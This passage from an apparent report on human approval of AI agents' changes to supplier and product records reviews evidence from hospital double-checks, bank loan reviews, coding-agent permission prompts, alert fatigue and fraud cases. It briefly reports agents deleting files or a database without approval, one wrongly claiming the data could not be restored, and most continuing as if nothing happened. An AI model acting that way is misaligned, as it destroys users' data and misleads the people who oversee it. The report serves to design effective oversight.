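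These percentages come from experiments in which people searched pictures. They may not apply to an approver who compares two account numbers, and are even less likely to apply to one who phones the supplier. But the same habit could form wherever nearly every request is good, and bad changes to master data are probably much rarer than one in a hundred.

A more accurate agent would still reduce the total number of errors that get through. On Wolfe's figures, an approver checking 1,000 requests would miss 35 bad ones if 500 were bad, but only 3 if 10 were bad. Forged emails are different, because thieves won't send fewer of them just because the agent records case quantities more accurately. As the agent makes fewer mistakes, frauds make up a larger share of the bad requests, and they reach an approver who has seen almost no errors for months.

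## Observations of approval in hospitals, banks and coding tools

Children's hospitals have for decades required a second nurse to check many medicines, so they show what happens to a second approval once it becomes routine. Banks and the makers of coding tools also have records of what people approve. None of these people were approving changes to supplier or product records, but they were doing their own jobs, and their mistakes had consequences.

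### Two nurses and one dose

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check most medicines independently, meaning the first nurse wasn't supposed to tell the second what the answer should be. The observers recorded what each nurse gave and how the pair checked it. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then looked for errors by comparing these records with the patients' charts.

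The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check of 36 of them (1.0%) and a primed check of 92.5%. The remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none. A manager who only counted second checks would have found that nurses followed the policy for more than 90% of these doses.

The double-checks had no clear effect on errors. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses when two nurses had checked and 71 when they had not. These rates are high because the reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the researchers calculated that the odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one.

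The margin of error runs from 0.65 to 1.21, so the true effect could be a useful reduction in errors or a small increase. The 231 doses without a full double-check may also have been unusually simple. Nurses in other studies say they skip the check when they think the risk is low. If the Sydney nurses did the same, those doses would have had fewer errors anyway, which would hide some of the benefit of checking. The study is strong evidence that nurses rarely check independently, but weaker evidence that primed checks are useless. It included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

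The policy left double-checking optional for the other 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of these, and errors were less likely when they did (odds ratio 0.71). The checks may not have caused the difference, so it is not clear evidence for letting people decide when they need a second opinion.

Suppose second checks never catch anything. Nurses give 100 doses in quiet moments and make errors in 20 of them, then give 100 in a rush and make errors in 40. They ask for a second check on 60 of the quiet doses but only 20 of the rushed ones. On average, the 80 checked doses will contain 20 errors (25%) and the 120 unchecked doses will contain 40 (33%). The odds ratio is 0.67, slightly better than the real figure, even though the checks caught nothing.

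Something like this could have happened in Sydney, where nurses were more likely to ask for an optional check after 6 p.m. and when they weren't multitasking. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and similar circumstances but couldn't measure how rushed or careful a nurse was. The bias could also run the other way. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, and if they asked because a dose was difficult, 0.71 may understate how much the checks helped.

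Voluntary checks may also work better because a nurse who asks for help usually has a particular doubt, so her colleague knows what to look for. An approver who finds a case quantity odd could likewise ask someone in the warehouse about it. But nothing about the forged email looks odd, so a company that relied on voluntary checks would probably pay the thief.

Each double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for her. At ten minutes each, 1,000 telephone calls to suppliers would take 167 hours. If a primed check of a supplier's record took as long as one on the ward, it would take almost two-thirds as long as an independent check by telephone and be much less useful.

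Better-controlled evidence is scarce. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses checked. In a randomised simulation cited by Westbrook and colleagues, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check noticed deliberate errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single checks. The second check seems to have helped, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

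Nurses did even worse under pressure in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, where they had a chance to catch 29 errors at the double-check and caught none. In 14 of these cases, they went over the incorrect step together and didn't notice the error.

All these studies counted errors, but hospitals also use double-checks to prevent theft. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) reviewed usable policies from 82 English hospital trusts. All 82 trusts required a double-check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, which staff might steal. Having to show a colleague the ampoule may make theft harder for a nurse, even if the colleague checks the dose badly. A primed check of a supplier's bank account might deter a dishonest employee in the same way, but studies of medication errors can't show how much.

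### How a check becomes a signature

The Sydney hospital's policy explained the independent check in detail and included a flow chart, so vague instructions were probably not the main problem. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of what goes wrong. One of the researchers, a pharmacist, spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in the north of England and interviewed staff and parents.

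Most medicines on these wards required an independent second check and the signatures of two registered nurses. The second nurse had her own patients, and the rooms for preparing medicines were often too small for two people to work in properly. The first nurse therefore did the work and then showed her colleague the result. One nurse said that people hold up the bottle, say that it's paracetamol and that they want 3 ml, and the other person "just says, yes or no". The researchers called the process "performative at best". Both nurses then signed, and their signatures looked the same as they would have after a proper check.

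Some nurses also thought the second check was unnecessary. One who had given the same dose for three shifts saw no reason to repeat the whole procedure: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This is a fair point about the prescription, but a nurse fills the syringe again each time, so the dose in it could still be wrong. An approver of master data has less reason to skip the check, because every request contains a new value, but may reason the same way about an agent that is usually right.

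Managers were reluctant to give up the rule. A medication safety officer said the children's service had immediately refused an offer to drop the second check for medicines given by mouth. Halligan and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have added medicines to their double-check lists after local errors. A company could easily do the same with sensitive fields, since each addition is easy to defend after an incident. Removing a field is harder because whoever does it has to accept the blame if something later goes wrong.

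Of the policies that Halligan and colleagues examined, 63% required the check to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do this or why it mattered. Of the 48 medication safety officers they also surveyed, only 4% said that staff always followed the policy, while 29% said most of the time and 33% some of the time. These are opinions from people who volunteered to answer, though they fit what observers saw on the wards.

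One officer pointed out that nurses tend to ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" The wording of the question also matters when an approver phones a supplier to check an account number. If she reads out 58201946 and asks whether it's correct, a busy clerk may just say yes. The clerk has to look the number up if she asks for it instead and compares the answer with the request.

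*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses omit checks and how hospitals have tried to change this. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague were common reasons, and some junior nurses were reluctant to question a senior one. In one British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps more than 90% of the time but independently checked the dose calculation only about 30% of the time. They were most likely to skip a step that required them to work out the answer themselves. For an approver, the equivalent would be comparing the supplier's name, number and address with the request but leaving out the telephone call.

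A neonatal unit in Malaysia retrained its nurses, put up posters and introduced a standard procedure. A year after the first observations, a second nurse checked only 4.7% of dose calculations, down from 79.3%. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to the difficulty of finding a second nurse and to reluctance to interrupt colleagues. Training can't help if nobody is free to do the check, or if an approver has 60 requests and no time for telephone calls.

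Other hospitals had more success. An American rehabilitation hospital gave nurses stickers to sign when they checked insulin, and documented checks rose from 35% to 72%. But this counts signatures, which the nurses in northern England also provided. There is better evidence from an American children's hospital, which counted the errors staff caught as well as the checks. It built a two-person check of infusion pumps into the routine pause before a procedure. The share of cases with a check rose from 0% to 90%, and staff caught four programming errors before the drugs reached a patient, though four is a small number and the hospital had no comparison group.

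Independent checks are harder to do on a hospital ward than in an office, because a child in pain can't wait for a second nurse to finish her rounds. Companies can usually delay a change to a supplier's account number, so they have less excuse for primed checks, in which the first person's answer influences the second. But an office can create the same pressure by counting how many requests each approver clears.

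### Risk managers and mortgage loans

The best field evidence that a second approver can help comes from a large European bank. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) analysed 76,372 mortgage applications there between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank rewarded its loan officers for the volume they lent, but paid its risk managers a fixed salary and blamed them when too many borrowers defaulted.

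A loan officer entered each applicant's details into software that produced a credit rating. The bank used this rating and the loan's size as a percentage of the property's value to determine who had to approve the loan. The officer could approve safer loans alone, but riskier ones also needed approval from a risk manager, who worked in another office and never spoke to the applicant. In May 2009 the bank began requiring this second approval for some combinations of rating and percentage that loan officers had previously approved alone.

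Defaults fell after May 2009 even where the rule stayed the same, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the risk managers' effect. Berg therefore measured how much further defaults fell among the combinations that newly needed approval. The odds ratio was 0.41, meaning that the odds of default fell by almost 60% more than the general decline would explain.

He also compared borrowers on either side of the new cutoff whose loans were worth 90% to 100% of the property's value. Loan officers alone approved borrowers with a rating of 5, and 4.36% of them defaulted within two years. A rating of 6 indicated slightly higher risk, but a risk manager had to approve those borrowers, and only 2.54% defaulted. There was no such drop between the two ratings before the bank changed the rule.

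Loan officers could have distorted this comparison by adjusting an applicant's figures to avoid a review. The bank's software kept their first entries, so Berg could use those instead of the final ones. The estimated reduction shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. A company that worries about its agents splitting or rewording requests to avoid approval should also keep the first version of each request.

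Risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed. Rejecting the other fifth could halve the default rate if the managers chose well. Suppose they review 1,000 applications, of which 50 would end in default, and reject 200, including 30 of those 50. Of the 800 remaining borrowers, 20 default, which is 2.5% instead of 5%. If these figures are roughly right, the rejected borrowers would have defaulted at a rate of 15%, which is also Berg's rough estimate.

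In this example, the risk managers have a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of about 18%, since they turn away 170 of the 950 people who would have repaid. This trade-off can make sense for a bank that earns a margin of about 1% a year on each loan and could lose far more on a default. It would work badly for supplier records if rejections were final, because almost one genuine change in five would fail. But a supplier can usually prove that an account is its own, so an approver can ask for more evidence before deciding.

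Berg's result also casts doubt on the idea that a second person must learn something new for the check to help. The risk managers saw the same documents as the loan officers and had less contact with the applicants. Berg attributes their success to different incentives. In one of his examples, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work, but nobody had included the cost. The risk manager had a reason to point out the omission, while the loan officer had a reason to overlook it.

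In that case the evidence was already in the file, so someone looking for problems could find it. An approver with a reason to be sceptical might likewise notice that a price list contradicts a proposed case quantity. Bank account changes still require the telephone call, even when the approver is sceptical.

Reviews may also help because loan officers who expect one bring better applications. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg compares risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints. He suggests that the advocate's presence was enough to make people propose suitable candidates, so the Church rarely rejected one. A company that replaces its clerks with agents may lose this part of the benefit.

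The economist Bob DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what explained them. Berg tested one alternative explanation, that risk managers had more experience. The benefit was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Brown, Schaller and colleagues reported less encouraging results from research on small-business lending, concluding that their findings pointed to "the limits of the four-eyes principle". According to Berg, they showed that loan officers responded to internal controls by inflating the subjective parts of their assessments. An approver who relies on the requester's account of a customer's prospects can expect a similar problem, particularly with credit limits, which leave more room for exaggeration than account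 numbers do.

### Approval prompts in a coding tool

Usage records from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, cover far more decisions than any study of a ward or a bank. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission prompts. In August it reported 97% and took this as a sign that many users were approving prompts without reviewing each command. The two figures may cover different users or kinds of prompt, so the difference isn't proof that users became less careful.

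A 97% approval rate does not show on its own that people weren't paying attention. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts and reject 30, giving both a 97% approval rate. The first user's agent proposes 30 bad commands, and she rejects exactly those. The second user's agent proposes 100 bad commands, but he rejects prompts at random, so he stops only about 3 of them. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a very careful user would approve nearly all of them.

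Telling the two users apart requires knowing which commands were bad, so Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention than the approval rate is.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely, and it may be right. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention something, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. The gap between 3% and 39% is partly due to a whole plan containing more to disagree with.

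This difference could still be useful when an agent proposes to change many records. An approver who sees 4,000 separate case quantities has little basis for judging them. If the agent first submits a plan to divide them all by 12, on the assumption that the prices are per bottle, anyone who knows the products can object to the reasoning. A plan helps less with a single bank account, because "replace the old number with the one in the email" sounds sensible.

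Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Only 5% had allowed every command, but another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Such a program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so this permission hardly limits the agent. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

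At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The approval rate excludes the actions that the agent then took without asking. A company that measures only how its approvers respond to requests would likewise miss any actions its agent took under a standing permission.

People who have used Claude Code for longer give it more freedom. Anthropic's February 2026 study, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Anthropic describes a gradual build-up of trust, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reproduced in The Greek Courier (2026), also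 gives the simpler explanation that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may just be learning to set it up as they wanted from the start. People who dislike giving an agent this much freedom may also stop using it before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A new user who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something seems wrong. Anthropic therefore interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise. The higher interruption rate is also evidence against the idea that experienced users have simply stopped watching.

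But many interruptions have nothing to do with danger. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder also reports that, in work done through Anthropic's programming interface, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.

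Watching an agent and interrupting it works well for programmers because they can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It works badly for changes to a supplier's bank details, because a payment may go out before anyone interrupts. It may be adequate for an agent that corrects product descriptions.

Programmers may also be unusual users of agents. Software development accounted for nearly half of agent activity through Anthropic's interface, while finance and the other business uses each accounted for no more than a few per cent. An accountant may never learn to write a permission rule, but may also be less able than a programmer to read the agent's actions.

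### Repeated clinical alerts

Doctors see many computer prompts, and their records help distinguish two explanations of approval fatigue. One is overload, where people receive more prompts than they can sort into useful and useless. The other is the habituation found in laboratory studies of security warnings.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. The clinicians received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and more than 300,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

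These doctors rejected nearly every warning and Claude Code's users approve nearly every command, but both groups choose the click that lets them carry on working.

Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so a clinician who would accept 20% of reminders might accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. About a quarter of the reminders repeated an earlier one to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Each increase of five percentage points in this share was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate.

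By contrast, clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Turan's model of an overloaded reviewer counts only how many requests she has handled, but these records suggest that how many arrive together and how many she has seen before also matter. The evidence is indirect because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than varying how many reminders each one received.

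The researchers found little sign of habituation, as acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no general decline over the following months. Only a flu vaccination reminder became clearly less effective after an early peak, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and clinicians who already received thousands of prompts a year may have been tired of them before the new ones arrived. In another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

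A low acceptance rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't show whether the decisions were correct, and many of the rejections were probably right. After dismissing a reminder once, clinicians dismissed 88% of its repeats for the same patient. This may have been a careless habit, but a doctor who knows a patient has refused a vaccine has good reason to dismiss the reminder every time. Ancker and colleagues couldn't review more than a million prompts by hand to find out which dismissals were mistakes.

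A useful prompt can also become a nuisance if it comes at the wrong time. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. An approver who gets a request about a supplier's bank account while closing the month's books is interrupted in much the same way.

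An agent can easily produce both of the patterns that were associated with lower acceptance. If it corrects a supplier's street in one request, the postcode in another and the contact name in a third, the approver sees the same supplier three times and learns little from the second and third requests. When a fourth request contains a new bank account, she may assume it's another minor correction.

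## Incidents and fraud surveys

When a failed second approval causes a large enough loss, a judge, regulator or inspector may publish what each person saw and did. Such reports can show how a control failed, but not how often it fails or how many errors it has stopped. If a company's approvers reject 99 forged account changes and confirm the hundredth, only the hundredth is likely to end up in court. Surveys cover far more companies, but they count only the incidents that respondents noticed and were willing to report.

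### Citigroup's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citigroup, which was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. According to East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022), the bank instead used its own money to repay the $894 million loan, which wasn't due until 2023.

Three people handled the payment, according to the February 2021 judgment by Judge Jesse Furman, who heard the bank's lawsuit in New York. One contractor entered it, a second checked it and a Citigroup manager gave the final approval, so the payment had two-person approval in the strict sense.

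The staff needed to pay out one group of lenders, and the easiest way to do this in the bank's loan software was to record the whole loan as repaid. To keep the principal (the sum originally lent) from leaving the bank, they had to change three settings to redirect it to an internal account, but they changed only one. The person who made the entry, the checker and the manager all believed that one was enough, so neither reviewer caught the error.

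The software then warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount. Some money was supposed to leave, so the warning matched the payment they thought they were making.

The approvers all missed the mistake for the same reason, so a fourth with the same training would probably have missed it too. An approver could have caught it by checking the bank's instructions, which listed all three settings. A screen showing the total about to leave the bank might have worked even better, because an approver could have seen that it was $894 million instead of $7.8 million without understanding the settings.

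Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022. Law360's case page, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), lists settlements with all ten in December 2022, 28 months after the payment.

This was a transaction rather than a change to master data, so the error occurred only once. But approvers of master data can share a mistaken belief in the same way. If everyone who maintains the wholesaler's product file thinks "case quantity" means cases per pallet, they will approve the wrong figure no matter how many of them check it.

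### A trader and 711 warnings

In Citigroup's trading error of 2 May 2022, one person approved their own entry. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software prepared to sell $444 billion of shares.

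The trader checked the value, but in a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the price. The price data was missing, so the software used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the real total. The trader was in effect comparing the entry with itself, like an approver who checks a new account number against the email that supplied it.

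A single window then displayed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader dismissed the rest together without reading them all. One of the dismissed warnings should have given the order's total value, but the missing market data had removed that figure too, so one fault had weakened two checks.

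The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A last window then displayed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

So much got through because the hard limit on value, $2 billion, applied to each company's shares separately, and the 291 remaining orders averaged about $670 million. Citigroup's New York desk had had a limit on the total since 2013, but the bank had not introduced it in Europe. An agent's bulk request can pass in the same way if software checks each of 4,000 case quantities separately but not their combined effect on purchasing.

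Two other teams could have raised the alarm. One was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its members were phoning trading desks and reading newswires to find out why European markets were falling, and didn't at first realise that their own bank might be the cause. The other team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and the team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

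The bank had already lost $2.7 million in May 2018 because of an unsorted alert queue. The PRA found that staff worked through alerts one by one because the software didn't rank them by size. They dealt with a rejected order to buy shares but didn't see the alert for the matching sale until the market had closed.

These were also transactions, and a trader has minutes to decide, while an approver of master data may have days. The window of warnings is still relevant to approval screens, because an approver can miss a serious warning if an agent attaches 40 minor ones to the same request.

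### Bank details changed in Baltimore

The city of Baltimore has several times changed a supplier's bank account at a thief's request. Unlike Citigroup's errors, these frauds involved master data, although people rather than agents made the changes.

In one case reported by CBS News, the city sent a transfer that the receiving bank identified as fraudulent and returned. On 5 January 2021, the hacker asked the city to switch the supplier's payments to a third bank. The request included a letter and a voided cheque in the supplier's name. Someone claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer also phoned the finance department to discuss the change. Two days later, the city paid $376,213 into the new account. When the bank froze the account, $38,730 was left in it.

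The thief had arranged the phone call, so it wasn't a second source, though it may have seemed like one. If an employee had hung up and called the supplier on a number the city held before the hacker's first request, the real finance chief could have said that the company hadn't changed banks. The city had at least two days to make that call. It also had good reason to do so after the transfer was returned, because another company's bank had just found something wrong with the supplier's details.

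Baltimore City's Office of the Inspector General investigated an earlier fraud in which a form redirected a supplier's payments to a different bank and replaced the supplier's contact person, so a call to the new contact could have reached the thief. The fraud surfaced in 2019, when the supplier complained that it hadn't received its money and the finance department replied that it had paid the invoices.

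A larger fraud began in December 2024 with a fake supplier contact form, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*. After employees changed the supplier's bank account, Baltimore paid the fraudster $1.52 million. The city recovered $721,236 and is still missing $803,384.

The Baltimore Banner, apparently describing the same fraud, reported that the employees had broken no city policies, because the fraudster submitted all the required documents. A second approver could have found the file complete and approved the change too. The bank that received the payment noticed that the account holder's name didn't match the supplier's, a mismatch the paperwork had hidden.

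### Attempts and losses

In business email compromise, criminals impersonate a supplier or an executive by email. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints of this fraud in 2025, according to IC3 (2026), and CyberScoop puts the reported losses at almost $3.05 billion. That averages about $123,000 per complaint, though a few very large thefts could account for much of the total. The total includes frauds that didn't involve a change to a supplier's record, such as a fake payment order from an executive, but leaves out losses that victims didn't report to the FBI.

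The January 2026 survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a body for corporate treasury staff, had 465 respondents in the United States. AFP (2026) reports that 76% of their organisations experienced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2025. That figure can include organisations that lost no money, because deleting one forged email could count as experiencing an attempt.

The table separates the two, with smaller organisations defined as those with annual revenue below $1 billion. The third row multiplies the first two.

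| AFP survey, 2025 | Smaller organisations | Larger organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced attempted or actual fraud | 67% | 81% |
| Lost money, among those that experienced it | 48% | 66% |
| Lost money, among all organisations | about 32% | about 53% |

AFP's announcement of the results, *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026), gives the 48% and 66% as shares of all organisations in each group. The survey report gives them as shares of only those that experienced fraud. The report is probably right, since it describes the figures more precisely. If the announcement were right, losses would be considerably more common than the third row suggests.

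Many of these losses did not involve supplier records. Cheques were the most common target, affecting 58% of organisations. A third of the affected organisations, or about a quarter of the whole sample, reported "manipulated" instructions for electronic payments, which are more closely related to supplier records. AFP does not say how many of those attempts changed a stored bank account.

AFP also states that 20 of every 100 attempts by fraudsters succeed. The survey counted organisations, and AFP doesn't explain how it arrived at a figure for attempts. Even if the figure is correct, it isn't a miss rate for approvers, because it would also include failures by banks, email filters and everyone else who might have stopped the fraud.

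About 94% of respondents said their organisations verify requests to transfer funds by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records, and most of those rated this very effective. They may be right, but treasury staff were assessing their own procedures, and the hospital studies found that staff often didn't follow rules about independent checks. The high rate of losses doesn't show that the calls fail, because it includes fraud that a call to a supplier can't stop, such as forged cheques.

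Two respondents gave examples. At one organisation, a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which passed every normal approval step. The scammer also asked the organisation to change the supplier's bank details, and somebody entered the new ones before the treasury department could confirm them. The invoice approvals did not protect against this change because it was made outside the invoice process.

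At the other organisation, an employee did phone to confirm the new bank details but used the number in the fraudster's email. The first payment still went to the right account, but only because the software hadn't saved the new details correctly. When the fraudster demanded the money again, the organisation sent it by wire, and the bank returned it because the fraudulent account couldn't receive wires. In a survey, this counts as an attempt without a loss, just as it would if an approver had caught it.

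### Product data at Target Canada

The US retailer Target opened its first Canadian shops in March 2013 and sought protection from its creditors less than two years later. Canadian Business interviewed nearly 30 former employees about what went wrong. Before the launch, staff had to enter details of about 75,000 products into new SAP software on a tight schedule. Many were young, had only a few weeks' training, and relied on suppliers for the figures.

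They entered inches where the software expected centimetres and gave a product's width, height and length in the wrong order. Some used the wrong currency, and others left out the codes needed for import duties. Products then didn't fit into shipping containers or onto shelves. An internal team estimated that the information was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in Target's US systems. One former employee recalled that "there was never any talk about accuracy". The software did not yet alert anyone to data-entry mistakes.

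In autumn 2012 Target stopped other merchandising work for a "data week" so that staff could confirm every detail with suppliers. A buyer might have 1,500 products with 50 to 80 fields each, or 75,000 to 120,000 values. One person checking them all in a 60-hour week would have two or three seconds for each value. Employees told the magazine that the exercise removed the worst errors, but departments were still holding similar drives the following year.

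Staff in Canada couldn't enter the corrections themselves, so they sent them to an office in India. One former employee said contractors there sometimes mixed up data that had been correct, while another thought they mostly did a good job. Having a second person handle a record can add errors as well as catch them, particularly when that person copies figures without any way to check them.

SCDigest's *Wrong Units of Measure on Cases Played Key Role in Disastrous Launch* (2014), relaying a Reuters report, describes warehouse workers who opened boxes and found 12 shirts where the computer system listed 24. With 100 such boxes, the software would count 2,400 shirts when there were 1,200, and might not reorder until well after the shirts had run out.

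SCDigest's editor had seen something similar in 1998, when workers moving goods between warehouses put the same label on cases of 12, 24 and 36 items. Nobody noticed until most of the stock was on the new shelves. The company then had workers inspect cases before they reached the conveyor and relabel those with the wrong label. This slowed the warehouse, but the check was independent because workers compared the label with the contents of the box.

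Nobody can tell how much of Target's failure was due to bad data. The company also ordered too much stock because its sales forecasts were very optimistic, and Fortune (2015) points to badly located shops and high prices. The estimate of 30% accuracy comes from anonymous former employees, not a published audit. The case involved people creating new records in a hurry, whereas an agent would more often be changing records that already work. It does suggest that a second approver would have achieved little without more time, since he would have had to check the same 75,000 products by the same launch date. Simple software rules could have caught some of the errors, such as a missing code, but not a wrong value that looked plausible, such as 24 shirts in a box instead of 12.

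### Agents that damaged files

The largest collection of incidents involving agents concerns files on people's computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports about coding agents, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't led to demonstrated harm.

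User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the agent asked, but the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Six reports belong to both groups.

In one of the researchers' illustrations, an agent asks to replace a word in a file, but the prompt contains a long line of code that few people could follow quickly. One option is to approve the command and not be asked again about that type of command. A user who chooses this has approved something they may not understand and has also given up the chance to review the next command of that type.

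A second approver can't help if the software makes changes without requiring approval, and two people may both approve a prompt that neither understands. These two problems need different solutions.

The 36% figure doesn't measure how often people fail to stop harmful actions, because most of the reports came from a website where programmers report software faults, and few people file a report when they reject a bad command and carry on working. The categories also overlap, with the AI model's mistakes contributing to 168 reports and weaknesses in the surrounding software to 218. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work, so some classifications are debatable.

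Of the reports of harm and demonstrated attacks where the outcome was clear, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Most users noticed straight away, but 10% found out only later. Late discovery is probably more common with supplier records because, unlike a missing file, a wrong account number causes no error message.

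The Replit incident of July 2025 involved data that was closer to business records. According to the user, the investor Jason Lemkin, the agent erased a database with details of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It did not need anyone's approval to do so. The agent reported that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

Neither the Replit incident nor the study of files is a well-documented case of an agent putting a wrong value into master data with a person's approval, so the evidence for that risk is indirect. Such a case could also be hard to recognise from outside the company. If an agent proposed a thief's account number and an accountant confirmed it, the company would probably report it as email fraud, and AFP's list of fraud sources has no category for the agent's part.

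## Tests of ways to keep approval effective

Many of the approvers who missed errors in hospitals and at Citigroup began by looking at someone else's answer. An old way to avoid this in research data entry is to have a second person type the same data without seeing the first version.

### Typing the value twice

In double data entry, two people type from the same form, software compares their entries, and a third person settles any differences. The method goes back to punched cards.

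*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results published between 1978 and 2008. Single entry left errors in 0.29% of fields and double entry in 0.14%. In a file of 4,000 case quantities, that would be about 12 errors with single entry and 6 with double entry. The highest error rates were 6.5% for single entry and 0.33% for double entry. Very few of the studies were controlled, though, so teams that typed everything twice may also have been more careful in other ways.

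Experiments that assign people to a method at random avoid this problem. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, had 195 students enter 30 data sheets each. Those who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who typed the data once. Maxim, Curtis and colleagues (2015), in *Double Entry*, found a smaller gap when they gave 101 students a file that already contained planted errors:

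| Checking method | Errors left, compared with double entry | Extra time double entry took |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the form aloud to oneself | 2 times as many | 34% |
| Comparing by eye | 2.4 times as many | 45% |
| Listening to a partner read the form | 4.7 times as many | 60% |

An approver on the telephone might naturally use the least accurate method, which is to follow the account number on her screen while the supplier reads it out.

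In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) tested 412 students and found that whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made their two entries match each other instead of the original sheet. The researchers suggest having a new person resolve mismatches.

The approver would open a request to change the packaging supplier's bank account that names the supplier but hides the proposed number. She would call the supplier on the number already on file, ask for the account number and type what she hears into an empty box. If the email was forged, the supplier's clerk would read out the old account number, 30417725, which wouldn't match the thief's, and the software would stop the change. The software shouldn't then show her both numbers, because she might decide that she had misheard and change hers to match, so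 a colleague should call the supplier again instead.

If she typed the number from the email instead, her entry would match the agent's, so the gate should show her the email only after she has entered the supplier's answer.

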